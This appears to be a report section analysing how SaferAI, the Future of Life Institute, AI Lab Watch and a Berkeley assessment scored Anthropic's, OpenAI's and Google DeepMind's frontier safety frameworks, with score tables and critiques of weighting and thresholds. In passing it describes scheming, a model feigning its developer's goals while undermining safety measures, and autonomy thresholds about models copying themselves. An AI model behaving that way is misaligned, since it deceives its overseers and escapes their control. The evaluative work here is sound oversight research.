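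SaferAI read everything the companies had made public, including research papers and the model cards that describe each new model. A company could earn credit for something it had done once, even if it had never promised to do it again. SaferAI left out internal governance, such as who makes decisions and who can challenge them, because it affects everything else a company does and scoring it separately might count the same strength twice.

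Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known AI researchers, endorsed the ratings, arguing that companies should not "grade their own homework". That is a good reason to want outside ratings, but it doesn't show that these scores were accurate.

### The judgment inside a threshold

All six companies did worst on risk tolerance, part of the dimension SaferAI considered most important. SaferAI argued that when a company chooses a capability threshold, it is also choosing, knowingly or not, how much risk to accept.

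SaferAI described a conversation its staff had often had about ASL-3. One person thinks the ASL-3 safeguards are too weak because, in some scenario, a model protected only by them could kill more than a million people. The other puts the chance of that at about 5% and thinks holding back would be at least as risky. They then disagree about whether a 5% chance of a million deaths is acceptable rather than about what the model can do, so testing the model cannot settle the argument.

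SaferAI wanted companies to start from that question. A company would first state its risk tolerance as a probability and a severity of harm. It would then estimate the risk of specific scenarios, as SaferAI had already suggested to OpenAI, and use the estimates to set how strong safeguards must be at each capability threshold.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company will accept at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that its model helps someone kill 1,000 people. It estimates that a model able to guide an amateur through making a pathogen would raise the chance to 1 in 500 without safeguards. The safeguards then have to cut the risk by a factor of 20, which means stopping about 95% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. Critics can dispute the tolerance, the 1 in 500 estimate, or the evidence for the 95%, whereas a framework with only a capability threshold and a list of safeguards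 gives them nothing as specific to dispute.

SaferAI suspected that some companies already made such estimates privately but did not publish them because the numbers would look unserious. It worried that private estimates would rely too heavily on a few experts and be too low, since companies in a race have an incentive to underestimate the danger.

*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025), a memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative that followed a meeting of experts, has since made a similar criticism. It says that frameworks often do not explicitly explain why a company chose its thresholds or how its test results relate to the severity and likelihood of harm. The memo also credits the frameworks with being agile and pragmatic, which international risk-management standards often are not.

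### Are the estimates too uncertain?

SaferAI's precedent was nuclear power, where engineers adopted probabilistic risk assessment, estimating the chance of each chain of failures that could lead to an accident. SaferAI acknowledged that the early estimates were poor, but producing them pushed experts to publish their methods. Outsiders criticised the methods, and the experts worked with regulators to improve them. The industry came to understand much better how reactors fail.

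One objection is that nobody can estimate the risks of AI well enough for the numbers to be meaningful. A reactor engineer can count how often a type of pump breaks, but there is no comparable record of terrorists using language models, and the models change every few months. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes a "notable lack of stable scientific consensus" in the field and attributes it to the pace of technological change.

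SaferAI answered that companies rely on an estimate anyway when they declare their safeguards sufficient, and that a hidden estimate is worse than a published one. This is a convincing argument for openness, but it doesn't show that the published estimates would be any good. SaferAI evidently saw the problem, because it began a research project on how to produce such estimates, starting with AI-enabled cyberattacks.

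In the revised edition of SaferAI's later study of twelve frameworks, Stelling and colleagues concede that defining risk tolerances and measuring AI risks "may require methods that do not yet exist". A company that copied the industry's best practice on every criterion would score 75% on governance but only 28% on risk analysis and evaluation. Low scores on risk analysis and evaluation partly reflect the state of the science, and it seems harsh to mark down a company for not using a method that does not yet exist.

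However, this uncertainty does not justify a company keeping its risk tolerance private, though it is a reason not to trust the company's risk estimates. A company can choose a tolerance without measuring anything. For example, it can decide that a 1 in 1,000 chance of a million deaths would be too much while having little idea whether a given model exceeds that limit.

The nuclear comparison is also weak because nuclear companies did not set the limits alone. The Centre for Future Generations' *Establishing AI risk thresholds* compares AI with nuclear energy, food, pharmaceuticals and aviation, and finds that government agencies commonly define the acceptable level of risk in those industries. Developers must then show that their products are safe enough, and outsiders inspect them repeatedly. SaferAI wanted AI companies to state a risk tolerance partly because regulators could impose one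 more easily than they could write capability thresholds for such a fast-changing technology. Until regulators impose one, a company that publishes a numerical tolerance is still setting its own limit, as Anderson-Samways and colleagues recognised when they borrowed tolerances from other industries.

### The dispute over Anthropic's version 2.0

Anthropic replaced its policy thirteen days after SaferAI published the ratings. Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) described version 2.0 as "a more flexible and nuanced approach" that kept the company's commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. On 23 October SaferAI cut Anthropic's rating from 2.2 to 1.9.

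SaferAI complained that Anthropic had replaced precise thresholds with general descriptions, and specific safeguards with objectives, promising to show later that it had met them. SaferAI had expected the policy to become more specific as the company learned more, and thought that outsiders now had to trust Anthropic to handle things properly. It also worried that a company under commercial pressure could move a loosely worded threshold as its models approached it.

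SaferAI's main example was the autonomy threshold for ASL-3.

| | Version 1.0, September 2023 | Version 2.0, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | Shows early signs of being able to copy itself and survive on its own | Fully automates the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, or dramatically speeds up AI scaling |
| How anyone would know | It succeeds at 50% of the tasks in an appendix | Anthropic argues, from tests of its choosing, that the model can or cannot do this |

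SaferAI was right that the policy had become harder to check. The alternative trigger in version 2.0 includes a number, a thousandfold increase in effective compute, but that number describes the progress of AI development, and nobody can use it to test a model before release.

The example combines two changes, though, because Anthropic had also replaced self-copying with automated research. This changes what counts as dangerous as well as how precisely the policy defines it, and a reviewer could reasonably like one change and dislike the other.

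The old 50% threshold was also less firm than SaferAI implied. The policy had made it part of the definition of ASL-3, but one outside reader noticed that Anthropic's May 2024 test report treated it as a warning line. The reader thought Anthropic should have amended the policy openly if it considered the threshold too low. Anthropic was therefore already treating its most precise threshold flexibly five months before removing it.

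A commenter who went through SaferAI's claims one by one agreed with about half of them. In the commenter's view, the new policy had a much higher threshold for AI research and a somewhat weaker standard for deploying ASL-3 models, but had hardly changed the threshold for biological and similar weapons or the security standard, which was vague in both versions. The commenter agreed that the new policy was vaguer overall, but doubted that the old one had precise thresholds apart from the 50% figure, and pointed out that Anthropic had elsewhere suggested the tasks behind that figure were only illustrative.

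Others were harsher than SaferAI. In the forum discussion *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, one critic complained that "practically nothing is predefined", including the tests, the safeguards and the responses to test results. The critic said staff would now design the tests as they went along and send a report to the chief executive, who had a strong incentive to release the model.

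A cut of 0.3 on a five-point scale seems about right for a change that made one important threshold much harder to check and left several others mostly unchanged. But by SaferAI's own argument, the old threshold lacked the kind of precision that matters most. It measured ability precisely, as a 50% success rate on a list of tasks, but neither version of the policy specified how many deaths Anthropic would risk.

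### The 2025 rebuild

SaferAI then replaced its method. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), by Campos and colleagues, added a fourth dimension, governance, which is the corporate structure a company needs to carry out the other three consistently. It also renamed mitigation "risk treatment". SaferAI turned the framework into a scoring system and published new ratings in July 2025. In December, Stelling and colleagues set out a later version with 65 criteria.

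Each criterion gets 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. A score of 0 means that the framework does not mention the subject, 50% means adequate information with important gaps, and 100% means exemplary practice. The steps are smaller at the ends because Stelling and colleagues thought it mattered more to distinguish nothing from almost nothing than to make fine distinctions in the middle. They multiply each score by a weight and add up the results. Each of the four dimensions counts for a quarter of the total.

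For a few criteria, the scorers instead take the higher of two scores, one for the company's own work and one for outside checks. A company can therefore get full marks for verifying its safeguards if the outside checks are strong, even if it has described little of its own work.

One researcher scored the first three dimensions and another scored governance. Two more reviewed the scores, and the team revised them until little disagreement remained. This should catch careless mistakes, but it doesn't measure how much two people would disagree if they scored the same framework separately, which GovAI's proposed survey would at least have done.

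SaferAI's biggest change in scope was to assess only the frameworks. Counting everything had favoured larger companies, which publish more research, and SaferAI wanted to reward lasting commitments over one-off good practice. As a result, a company gets no credit for excellent work outside its framework and can get credit for promises it doesn't keep. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although its framework had committed it to sharing test results.

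### One score, step by step

The Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's ratings in its own assessments and published some of the scoring sheets in July 2025. Its sheet on risk analysis and evaluation includes everything needed to reproduce the scores for setting a risk tolerance.

| | Anthropic | xAI |
|---|---|---|
| Describes its tolerance in words | 25% | 90% |
| Gives probabilities for described scenarios | 0% | 75% |
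| Gives numbers for both probability and severity | 0% | 50% |
| *Average of these three* | *8.3%* | *71.7%* |
| Process for choosing the tolerance | 0% | 0% |
| **Score: 80% of the average plus 20% of the process** | **7%** | **57%** |

For Anthropic, the three criteria average (25 + 0 + 0) ÷ 3, or 8.3%, and 80% of that is 6.7%. For xAI, they average (90 + 75 + 50) ÷ 3, or 71.7%, and 80% of that is 57.3%. The process score adds nothing to either company's score, because no company had consulted the public or a regulator about its risk tolerance, or explained why that tolerance differed from those in other industries.

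This put xAI ahead of Anthropic on the dimension overall, 31% to 26%, although Anthropic scored twice as high on turning a risk tolerance into thresholds and safeguards. xAI did much worse at looking for dangers, scoring only 5% on the sheet in the Future of Life Institute's *Risk Identification* (2025).

The same arithmetic gives these shares of the total score for each criterion under the December 2025 weights.

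| Criterion | Share of total |
|---|---|
| Justifying which known risks the framework leaves out | 5.0% |
| A policy to halt development if safeguards fall short | 3.3% |
| Involving external auditors | 2.5% |
| A tolerance with numbers for probability and severity | 2.3% |
| Protecting and encouraging staff who raise concerns | 0.8% |

Stelling and colleagues weighted each criterion by its importance for effective risk management, but the weights are hard to reconcile with SaferAI's priorities. SaferAI had argued since 2024 that companies should above all state a numerical risk tolerance, yet explaining why a framework omits some risk counts for more than twice as much. Anthropic's total would have risen by only about six points if it had published a perfect, fully quantified tolerance, and would have fallen by less than two if it had scrapped its policy on halting development.

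This happens because the weights multiply at each level. Tolerance is 35% of a dimension worth a quarter of the total, and its criteria split that share. It seems quite possible that nobody deliberately chose the resulting 3.3% weight for halting development. Readers who think halting is the most important commitment a company can make may want to look up that score separately. In December, Meta scored 75% on halting, Anthropic and xAI 50%, OpenAI 25% and Google DeepMind 10%.

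### The 2025 scores

In July 2025 SaferAI gave Anthropic 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%, and rated no company better than "weak". The December paper extended the ratings to all twelve companies with frameworks, using the texts available that October. The last column below is the average of the rounded scores for the first three dimensions.

| Company | Identification | Analysis and evaluation | Treatment | Governance | Total | Total without governance |
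|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 35% | 29% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 25% | 38% | 39% | 33% | 32% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 42% | 25% | 20% |
| Meta | 23% | 30% | 20% | 15% | 22% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 18% | 27% | 12% | 20% | 22% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 27% | 19% | 16% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 22% | 18% | 17% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 19% | 17% | 16% |
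| Nvidia | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% | 13% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 17% | 10% | 7% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% | 8% |

Anthropic ranks first only because of its governance score. If only the other three dimensions counted, OpenAI would rank first, and G42, which had SaferAI's help with its framework, would drop from third to fifth. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer, a trust outside the board that receives its safety reports, and strong protections for staff who report problems. OpenAI has a stronger advisory committee and board oversight, but scored zero on whether it has an executive in charge of risk.

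Governance probably belongs in the ratings, since a good plan is of little use if nobody has to follow it. But SaferAI's original worry about double counting was justified. The revised edition credits Anthropic twice for promising to notify the authorities if a model needs more than ASL-2 protection, once under treatment and once under governance, where the promise counts as sharing information with government.

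Some of the lowest scores are the most informative because they are nearly the same for every company. Eight of the twelve companies got zero for searching for unknown risks, and the other four got 10%, mostly for passing remarks. No company promised to let outside testers publish their findings without interference, and none gave a full numerical risk tolerance. A small change in weights or a stricter scorer would not affect these results, and they don't depend on how the companies are ranked.

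The prose and the table in the first edition of the December paper sometimes differ. For example, in the prose Amazon has the top score for treatment, 41%, but in the table Anthropic has that score and Amazon has 23%. The table is consistent with the scores for individual criteria, so it is the safer source.

### Did the frameworks change, or the scoring?

Anthropic scored 2.2 out of 5 and later 35%. The two scores measure different things, so converting the first to 44% does not make the change a nine-point fall.

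| Anthropic's score | What had changed since the previous score |
|---|---|
| 2.2 out of 5, 2 October 2024 | First rating |
| 1.9 out of 5, 23 October 2024 | The framework, replaced by version 2.0 |
| 35%, July 2025 | The criteria, weights, scale and scope, with governance added |
| 35%, December 2025 | Some criteria and many individual scores |

The October 2024 cut is the only clear case of a policy change lowering Anthropic's score. By July 2025, SaferAI had changed its method so much that nobody can say what Anthropic would have scored under the old one. The new method helped Anthropic by adding governance, but probably hurt it by ignoring the company's research papers and model cards.

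SaferAI changed its methodology between July and December, although Stelling and colleagues write that they "keep our methodology fixed" so that readers can track each company's progress. Under several criteria, SaferAI checked in July whether a company had done something for "most" risks, and in December whether it had done so for all of them. SaferAI also merged some criteria, which reduced the number for risk identification from twelve to nine.

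OpenAI is a good test of how much this mattered, because it did not change its framework between April 2025 and the December assessment. Its score for risk analysis and evaluation fell from 34% to 25%. Its score for describing capability thresholds in words fell from 90% to 50%, which the change from "most" to "all" may explain. But its score for justifying the risks it left out rose from 10% to 50%, even though the wording of that criterion had become slightly stricter, so the scorers must have judged the same text more generously.

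None of this shows in the totals, which were 33% for OpenAI and 22% for Meta both times. The July sheets gave Meta 33% and 36% on the first two dimensions, so its total could be 22% only if it averaged about 10% on the other two. In December it averaged about 18% on those two. Either the scores moved in opposite directions and cancelled out, or the July total came from a different round of scoring than the sheets did.

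xAI's tolerance score fell furthest, from 57% in July to 13% in December. The company had replaced its draft framework in August, which might seem to explain it. However, when Stelling and colleagues list the August changes that lowered xAI's scores, they mention weaker promises about outside testing and more use of "may", and nothing about tolerance. Stricter scoring is the likelier cause, and the lower figure is easier to defend. The numerical limits in xAI's finished framework are about how its model behaves on tests, which is not the same as how likely anyone is to get hurt.

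The frameworks did get weaker in some respects, and here the evidence is the companies' own words. In 2023 OpenAI had promised a continuing search for unknown kinds of catastrophic risk, which Titus and SaferAI both praised, and it removed the promise in 2025. Stelling and colleagues compared two versions of Google DeepMind's framework and found several changes in the same direction:

- **Thresholds:** the February 2025 version defined one danger as speeding up AI progress substantially, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate. The September version dropped both the example and the dates.
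- **Competitors:** the September version allowed the company to justify a release partly by how little risk it added to what competitors had already released.
- **Governance:** the earlier version named three internal councils that might review decisions. The later one mentions only an "appropriate governance function".

Google DeepMind's total was 20% both before and after these changes, so a reader who followed only the total would have missed them. Comparing the two passages on thresholds would have been more informative. This is the best reason to use the detailed scores and quotations that SaferAI publishes and to treat the totals as a rough guide.

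### The 2026 revision

Stelling and colleagues were still revising their paper when Anthropic released version 3.0 of its policy in February 2026. They credited Anthropic for explaining at length why it had dropped its commitment to pause, which Google DeepMind and xAI had not done for their own changes. The scores they discuss are still based on the earlier policy.

Rescoring again changed some of the numbers. OpenAI's score for external audits and Meta's for spotting new risks after release both fell from 75% to 50%. G42's score for internal audits was 50% in the first edition, but in the revised edition it is 25% in one passage and 10% in another. These are large differences for a single criterion, but they have little effect on the totals. The governance scores of OpenAI and G42 each fell by four points, which lowered each company's overall score by one point.

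A gap of one or two points between companies, such as Anthropic's lead over OpenAI, therefore means very little. The gap between either of them and Cohere is far too large to attribute to the scorers, though Cohere wrote its framework for a different set of harms.

SaferAI does not appear to have scored version 3.0 or any later version of Anthropic's policy. Williams and Freund call version 3.0 the policy's most significant update yet, so the 35% score is a poor guide to the current text. Anthropic could drop its commitment on halting development, which had impressed Titus most, and keep roughly the same score. Losing all credit for that commitment would lower its score by about 1.6 points under SaferAI's weights, and its new risk reports might well earn those points back elsewhere.

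## Scorecards that grade the whole company

In 2025 SaferAI narrowed its ratings to the text of the frameworks. The Future of Life Institute and Zach Stein-Perlman graded whole companies, including their published research and lobbying. The framework is a small part of the Institute's grade, and Stein-Perlman's 2025 scorecard has no category for it. In the Institute's first edition, Google DeepMind ranked above OpenAI overall, even though the reviewers scored its framework slightly lower.

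### Seven reviewers and 42 indicators

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index 2024*, published on 11 December 2024, graded Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Zhipu AI, xAI and Meta. Max Tegmark, the Institute's president, invited seven reviewers. Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, David Krueger and Tegan Maharaj are AI researchers, Atoosa Kasirzadeh is a philosopher and AI researcher, Jessica Newman studies AI governance at UC Berkeley, and Sneha Revanur founded a youth organisation that campaigns for AI regulation.

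The Institute favoured academics and people from nonprofits to limit conflicts of interest. That kept out company employees, but the reviewers still had strong views. Bengio had publicly endorsed SaferAI's ratings two months earlier, so the two reviews are not completely independent.

Between May and November 2024, the Institute's staff compiled evidence about each company in grading sheets that linked to the sources. They also sent the companies 85 questions. xAI and Zhipu AI answered them, while Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta only pointed to material they had already published. OpenAI declined to take part. A company that did not engage with the survey lost one grade step on transparency.

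The sheets covered 42 indicators in six domains. Reviewers gave each company one letter grade per domain, weighing the indicators as they saw fit and drawing on anything else they knew. Each domain had at least four reviewers, so a score may average only four people's impressions. The scores below run from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+.

| Domain | Indicators | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
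|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | C+ (2.67) | C (2.10) | C (2.10) |
| Current harms | 9 | B- (2.83) | C+ (2.50) | D+ (1.68) |
| Safety frameworks | 8 | D+ (1.67) | D- (0.80) | D- (0.90) |
| Existential safety strategy | 4 | D+ (1.57) | D (1.10) | D- (0.93) |
| Governance and accountability | 10 | C+ (2.42) | D+ (1.68) | D+ (1.43) |
| Transparency and communication | 5 | D+ (1.63) | D (1.13) | D- (0.88) |
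| **Overall** | **42** | **C (2.13)** | **D+ (1.55)** | **D+ (1.32)** |

### How six domains became one grade

Averaging the letter grades does not reproduce the overall scores. If a C+ is worth 2.3, a D+ 1.3 and so on, Anthropic's six grades average 1.87, but its overall score is 2.13. Google DeepMind's grades average 1.38, compared with an overall score of 1.55, and OpenAI's average 1.12, compared with 1.32.

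The Future of Life Institute says it averaged the reviewers' grades within each domain, but it does not say how it combined the domains. A plain average of the six domain scores matches the overall score for all three companies. For example, Anthropic's scores of 2.67, 2.83, 1.67, 1.57, 2.42 and 1.63 average 2.13.

Averaging the letter grades gives a lower result than averaging the scores because the Institute rounds each of the six scores down to a letter. Anthropic's framework score of 1.67, for example, became a D+ although it was only 0.03 short of a C-.

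The same formula reproduces xAI's published score but not quite those of the other two companies. It gives Zhipu AI 1.125 and Meta 0.67, while their published scores are 1.11 and 0.65. Rounding could account for a difference of 0.01 at most, and the Institute doesn't explain the rest. Using the formula's scores wouldn't change either company's letter grade.

With equal weights, the framework counts for a sixth of the total. So does the current harms domain, which includes whether a company offsets its carbon emissions and whether it trains on its users' conversations.

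The framework probably counts for slightly more than a sixth of the overall grade, because it also appears in other domains. For example, reviewers gave Anthropic credit for its RSP under governance, and the evidence on risk assessment included the forecasts that Anthropic and OpenAI had promised in their frameworks. Reviewers did not score the indicators separately, so nobody can work out how much this added.

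### What the reviewers thought of the frameworks

The panel read version 2.0 of Anthropic's RSP and the first versions of the other two frameworks. The grading sheets quoted or summarised each company's position on risk domains, thresholds, evaluations, decision-making, mitigations, pauses, internal adherence and outside assurance.

To save space, staff included OpenAI's risk levels for cybersecurity in the sheets but not those for its other three categories, and they left out Google DeepMind's table of deployment safeguards. Reviewers who wanted to see the omitted material had to follow a link to the original.

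The Future of Life Institute told reviewers to grade on an absolute scale, with a definition for each letter:

| Grade | Would the framework keep risks acceptable? | Outside checks on compliance |
|---|---|---|
| A | Rigorously guaranteed | Robust enforcement |
| B | Yes, with a high degree of confidence | Robust oversight |
| C | Probably | Oversight that encourages compliance |
| D | It might, or the company is still writing it | None required |
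| F | No, or the company has no plan to write one | None required |

This is a much harder test than the counts of commitments by SaferAI and the Leverhulme Centre, because reviewers must predict whether the framework would work. Some reviewers may have thought an A was impossible. In comments published with the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2024), Russell wrote that it did not seem possible to provide a quantitative guarantee of safety with the current approach to AI. A reviewer who believes that cannot honestly give any framework an A, however well written it is.

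Anthropic scored 1.67, between "might" and "probably" on the scale. OpenAI and Google DeepMind scored just under 1.0, the value of a D. A D is also the grade for a company that has not finished its framework, so both would have scored slightly higher with an unpublished draft if the reviewers had followed the scale strictly. They evidently did not, since xAI told the Institute that it was writing a framework and still averaged 0.35, an F. Meta and Zhipu AI got the same score, although both had promised in Seoul to produce a framework.

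The panel preferred Anthropic's framework because it was the most comprehensive and gave more guidance on carrying it out. Anthropic also had the best plans for outside oversight, though the reviewers thought them insufficient. They found that the OpenAI and Google DeepMind frameworks had too little detail for an outsider to tell whether they would work, so those two grades reflect uncertainty as well as dislike.

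Other criticisms applied more widely:

- None of the three companies had been specific enough about when and how it would pause. One reviewer wanted outside events and expert opinion to be able to trigger a pause, as well as the company's own tests.
- One reviewer wanted a more precise description of a catastrophe, and clearer thresholds.
- Several thought that nobody could trust a framework to report risks accurately without strong outside review.

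The complaint about pauses fits Google DeepMind better than OpenAI, whose stopping rule was firmer.

The Institute reports the panel's averages and an anonymous summary of its comments, so readers can't tell whether the reviewers agreed that OpenAI deserved a D- or some gave it a C and others an F.

### When the overall grade misleads

Anthropic's overall C is the grade people are most likely to quote from the 2024 index, but its framework received a D+, two steps lower. Citing the C as the panel's opinion of the RSP overstates that opinion, because a C on the framework scale means the policy will probably keep risks acceptable, and the panel did not conclude that.

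The overall grade also reverses the order of Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Google DeepMind led by 0.23 points overall, and about 60% of that lead came from scores on current harms. In one test the panel saw, attackers elicited 8 violations from Google DeepMind's model and 67 from OpenAI's. Google DeepMind also earned praise for its watermarks. These are good reasons to prefer its products, but they are unrelated to its framework.

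OpenAI's lead on frameworks was only 0.10 points, roughly the difference if one of the four reviewers changed a grade by one step. The framework scores are therefore weak evidence that OpenAI's framework was better and no evidence that it was worse, though a reader might conclude the latter from the overall ranking.

Zhipu AI, which had no published framework, finished 0.21 points behind OpenAI, which had published its framework a year earlier. The Future of Life Institute had considered a bonus for smaller companies and wrote that leaving it out did not change the ranking. Whether that is true depends on the size of the bonus, which the Institute describes in one place as a third of a point and in another as a third of a grade step. A third of a point on the overall score would have taken Zhipu AI to 1.44, ahead of OpenAI's 1.32.

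In principle the gap can be much wider. A company with a B in five domains and an F for its framework would average 2.5, a C+, and would have ranked first in the 2024 index by a clear margin.

Companies can also raise their overall grade without changing their framework. The next edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025), suggested that Anthropic, among other improvements, publish its full whistleblowing policy. That would be worthwhile, but it would not make the framework's capability thresholds clearer.

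The overall grade is still useful for judging which company behaves more responsibly, because a framework consists mostly of promises and the index also covers what companies have done. OpenAI, for instance, got a C for risk assessment partly because the panel was impressed by its studies of whether models help people cause harm. Before releasing its o1-preview model, OpenAI had 44 experts with doctorates compare the model's answers about biological risks with those of human specialists. It also gave METR and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, several weeks of access. But readers need the framework grade to judge whether OpenAI's policy would stop a dangerous release.

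Stelling and colleagues scored only the frameworks. They acknowledge that their ranking differs from those of the index and AI Lab Watch, and note that other assessments use broader indicators. Anyone citing the Institute on a framework should give the framework grade, the edition, and the version of the policy the panel read.

### The framework grade after 2024

The Future of Life Institute added SaferAI's indicators to the evidence for the July 2025 edition of its scorecard. The Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) shows a wide gap on governance, with 48% for Anthropic, 38% for OpenAI and 16% for Google DeepMind.

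In December 2025 all three companies got a C+ for their frameworks. Google DeepMind and OpenAI had each risen five grade steps in a year, and both had replaced the documents that the first panel read. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) lists version 2.2 of Anthropic's RSP, version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework alongside the European code of practice.

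The evidence had therefore changed along with the frameworks, and nobody regraded the 2023 and 2024 texts by the new method. Some of the rise in scores may reflect real improvement, since Google DeepMind's first framework was unfinished and had much to improve. But Stelling and colleagues found several places where Google DeepMind's version 3.0 was weaker than the previous version.

The three frameworks could also differ in quality despite their identical grades. Under the Institute's rounding, a C+ covers scores from 2.3 to just under 2.7, so two companies with a C+ could be almost 0.4 points apart. That is more than the gap between Google DeepMind and OpenAI in the 2024 index.

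The panel's comments on newer frameworks in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) are more informative. The panel said that Meta had the only thresholds based on outcomes but set the trigger for mitigations too high. It also said that xAI put numbers on its thresholds without explaining what mitigations would follow if a model crossed one.

The three companies separated again in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026).

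| Company | Framework, December 2024 | Framework, December 2025 | Framework, summer 2026 | Overall, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | D+ | C+ | B- | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | D- | C+ | C+ | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | D- | C+ | C | C (2.01) |

In 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a higher grade overall than for their frameworks. By 2026, the overall grade was a step below the framework grade for Anthropic and OpenAI, and the same for Google DeepMind, though OpenAI missed an overall C+ by 0.02 points. Because the gap varies by year and company, no fixed correction can turn an overall grade into a grade for the framework.

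Anthropic's B- is surprising because it is the best grade its framework has received so far, even though Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment to pause in February 2026. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that the summer 2026 panel of seven experts considered evidence up to 3 June. The panel noticed Anthropic's change and concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or removed such commitments. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) made this retreat its headline.

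The panel may have given more weight to Anthropic's new risk reports than to the commitment it dropped, much as Williams and Freund did. Reviewers may also have become more generous, or started to compare the companies with one another. If the 2024 definitions still applied, a grade close to a B would mean considerable confidence that the framework keeps risks acceptable, backed by robust outside oversight. That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's policy, which requires outside reviews only in narrow circumstances. The grade is better evidence that the panel preferred Anthropic's framework to the others than that the framework is now strong.

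### AI Lab Watch

Stein-Perlman started a scorecard of whole companies several months before the Institute published its own. Stein-Perlman (2024) announced it in *Introducing AI Lab Watch* on 30 April 2024 as an unfunded, one-person project. Stein-Perlman listed actions that would make AI development safer, then checked which companies were taking them.

A reader in the discussion of *Introducing AI Lab Watch* said that the 2024 version rated OpenAI and Anthropic as the least bad, and worried that a list of good actions would miss the incentives that push a company to take risks. Another reader thought that Google had better information security than either OpenAI or Anthropic. Stein-Perlman had the same impression, but had found it hard to assess a company's security with objective criteria and public information. A large company with decades of experience protecting data may publish no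 more about its security than a startup does.

In May 2025 Stein-Perlman replaced the scorecard with one written from scratch. These are the scores on AI Lab Watch (2025) as of 13 July. "Scheming" means that a model pretends to share its developer's goals while working against its safety measures.

| Category | Weight | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27% | 44% | 29% | 32% |
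| Preventing scheming | 21% | 3% | 8% | 2% |
| Boosting safety research | 14% | 68% | 56% | 37% |
| Preventing misuse | 12% | 12% | 4% | 5% |
| Preparing for extreme security | 12% | 3% | 5% | 0% |
| Sharing information about risks | 8% | 35% | 13% | 32% |
| Planning | 6% | 14% | 26% | 0% |
| **Weighted total** | **100%** | **27%** | **21%** | **17%** |

Google DeepMind was now ahead of OpenAI, but the criteria had changed too, so this doesn't show that it had overtaken OpenAI in practice.

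The framework affects these totals only indirectly, for example if it leads a company to test its models better. Stein-Perlman criticised the frameworks themselves in separate posts. Google DeepMind's 21% is a particularly poor measure of its framework, because more than a third of it comes from publishing safety research and helping outside researchers. Without that category, and with the other weights scaled up to compensate, Anthropic would have 21%, Google DeepMind 15% and OpenAI 14%. Google DeepMind's lead over OpenAI would shrink from nearly four points to about one.

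The site describes the scores and weights as "largely judgment calls", and Stein-Perlman (2025) wrote in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, "I don't feel great about the numbers". When a reader asked why, in that case, there were so many of them, Stein-Perlman replied that they conveyed real information and were much better than any existing substitute. Another reader asked what a score of 37% meant. It is roughly the share of the desired actions that a company has taken, weighted by one person's view of their importance.

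The low scores are easier to draw conclusions from, because no plausible change of weights would make them good. No company scored above 8% on preventing scheming or above 5% on preparing for extreme security.

Stein-Perlman stopped maintaining the site in September 2025, leaving open the possibility of returning or handing it to someone else.

### The Berkeley assessment of 2026

In April 2026, a UC Berkeley assessment checked Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta against a list of high-priority practices for managing the risks of general-purpose AI. eWeek, which gives no scores or ranking, reports that the companies followed the practices to varying degrees and that the assessment recommended better documentation and controls in areas such as risk assessment and the management of models after release.

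The list probably comes from the *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025), a guide from Berkeley's AI Security Initiative and other researchers at the university. The guide adapts general risk-management standards to developers of large models, and covers how they should identify, analyse and reduce risks. If the list does come from the guide, the assessment covers each company's risk management as a whole, and a company could do well by following good practices that its framework never mentions. The assessment would also be linked to the 2024 index, because Newman, one of the index's seven reviewers, directs the initiative.

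## Where the verdicts disagreed and why

Four groups have scored all three companies, some on their frameworks alone and others on the company as a whole. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024) and its later editions grade both, so the table gives the framework grade first and the overall grade second. The figures in SaferAI's last row come from *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026).

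| Date | Review | Versions | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues | RSP 1.0; no framework from the other two | 82% | 74% | 75% |
| October 2024 | SaferAI | First version of each | 2.2 out of 5, "moderate" | "Weak" | "Weak" |
| December 2024 | Future of Life Institute | RSP 2.0; first versions of the other two | D+ / C | D- / D+ | D- / D+ |
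| July 2025 | SaferAI | RSP 2.2; Preparedness Framework 2; Google DeepMind's February 2025 version | 35% | 33% | 20% |
| July 2025 | Future of Life Institute | As above | C / C+ | C / C | D+ / C- |
| July 2025 | AI Lab Watch | None; scored what companies do | 27% | 17% | 21% |
| December 2025 | SaferAI | RSP 2.2; Preparedness Framework 2; Google DeepMind's version 3.0 | 34% | 33% | 20% |
| December 2025 | Future of Life Institute | As above | C+ / C+ | C+ / C+ | C+ / C |
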